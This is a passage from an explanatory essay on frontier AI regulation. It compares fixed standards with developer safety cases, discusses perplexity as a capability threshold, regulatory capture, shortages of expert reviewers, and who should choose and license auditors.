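> perplexity = (1 ÷ the probability the model gives to the whole text)^(1/*N*)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose a model divides a text into three pieces and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The whole text has a probability of 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If another company's model gives the same text the same probability but divides it into two pieces, its perplexity is the square root of 64, which is 8. The second model looks much worse, although it predicted the text equally well.

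A standard could remove this problem by fixing the text and the unit of measurement, but others would remain. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore pass a threshold in practice while its perplexity barely changed. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

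Perplexity would only determine when a company owes everyone an explanation of its safeguards. This division makes sense because a shared measurement can start the process and a safety case can provide the explanation. But if each company measured its own models and approved its own safety case, competitors would have little reason to trust the result.

### Who should judge?

Supporters of standards can argue that standards provide legal certainty. A company that knows the test before it spends money can plan for it, and an official who applies the same test to a large company and a small one is less likely to favour either. A safety case provides less legal certainty because it gives inspectors more to disagree about.

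The same rules can, however, be harder for a small developer to meet, because it may struggle to afford the staff and audits that a large one already pays for. It may also have to buy the standard itself. In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

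Safety cases have the advantage over standards when risks are new. Companies kept releasing models while the EU waited for its standards and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. A developer can add a newly discovered danger to a safety case within days, but can also leave it out.

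Critics of standards bodies worry about capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Committees depend on experts, and for frontier AI many of those experts work for the companies concerned. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the White House accord describes controls the big laboratories already have. If Congress later made the accord law, those laboratories would comply from the first day, while smaller rivals would have to pay to catch up. The argument rests on incentives, and the newsletter doesn't identify a competitor that the accord has harmed. Capture can leave rules too weak to protect the public, but it can also make them so costly that they protect the incumbents. To avoid both, a committee needs members who don't work for the companies and can afford to attend.

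Safety cases aren't immune to capture either, since a regulator who deals with the same company for years may come to share its assumptions.

The shortage of experts may be the harder constraint. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. At that rate, a regulator with six reviewers could complete 18 reviews a year, but it would need to complete 60 if five developers each released a model every month. It could review only the most dangerous models, or use standards to settle definitions and test methods in advance so its reviewers could concentrate on the disputed steps.

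*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation that would put evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could come from the government or from government-licensed private organisations, an arrangement partly modelled on bank supervision (Business Standard, *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). Amodei would also let the government block models it considers unsafe (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). The head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek objected in Business Standard that nobody could enforce a threshold for blocking models until reliable measures of capability exist. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, whatever an evaluator concluded.

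Private auditors could add to the supply of experts, but people disagree about who should choose them. The Cato Institute likes that the White House accord lets each laboratory pick its own auditor without a government licence, which avoids the usual problems of official licensing. Auditors have asked for more rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The company she runs certified IBM's management system for Granite and sells the accredited services she discusses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

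Established auditors would gain from rules that keep cheaper rivals out, so their support for such rules proves little by itself. Their worry is still reasonable, because a laboratory has a strong commercial reason to choose an auditor who promises a favourable letter in a fortnight over one who needs three months to read its safety case. Licensing would exclude some bad auditors, but the laboratory could still pick the most lenient licensed auditor. A regulator could remove that choice by appointing the auditor itself and charging the laboratory for the audit.
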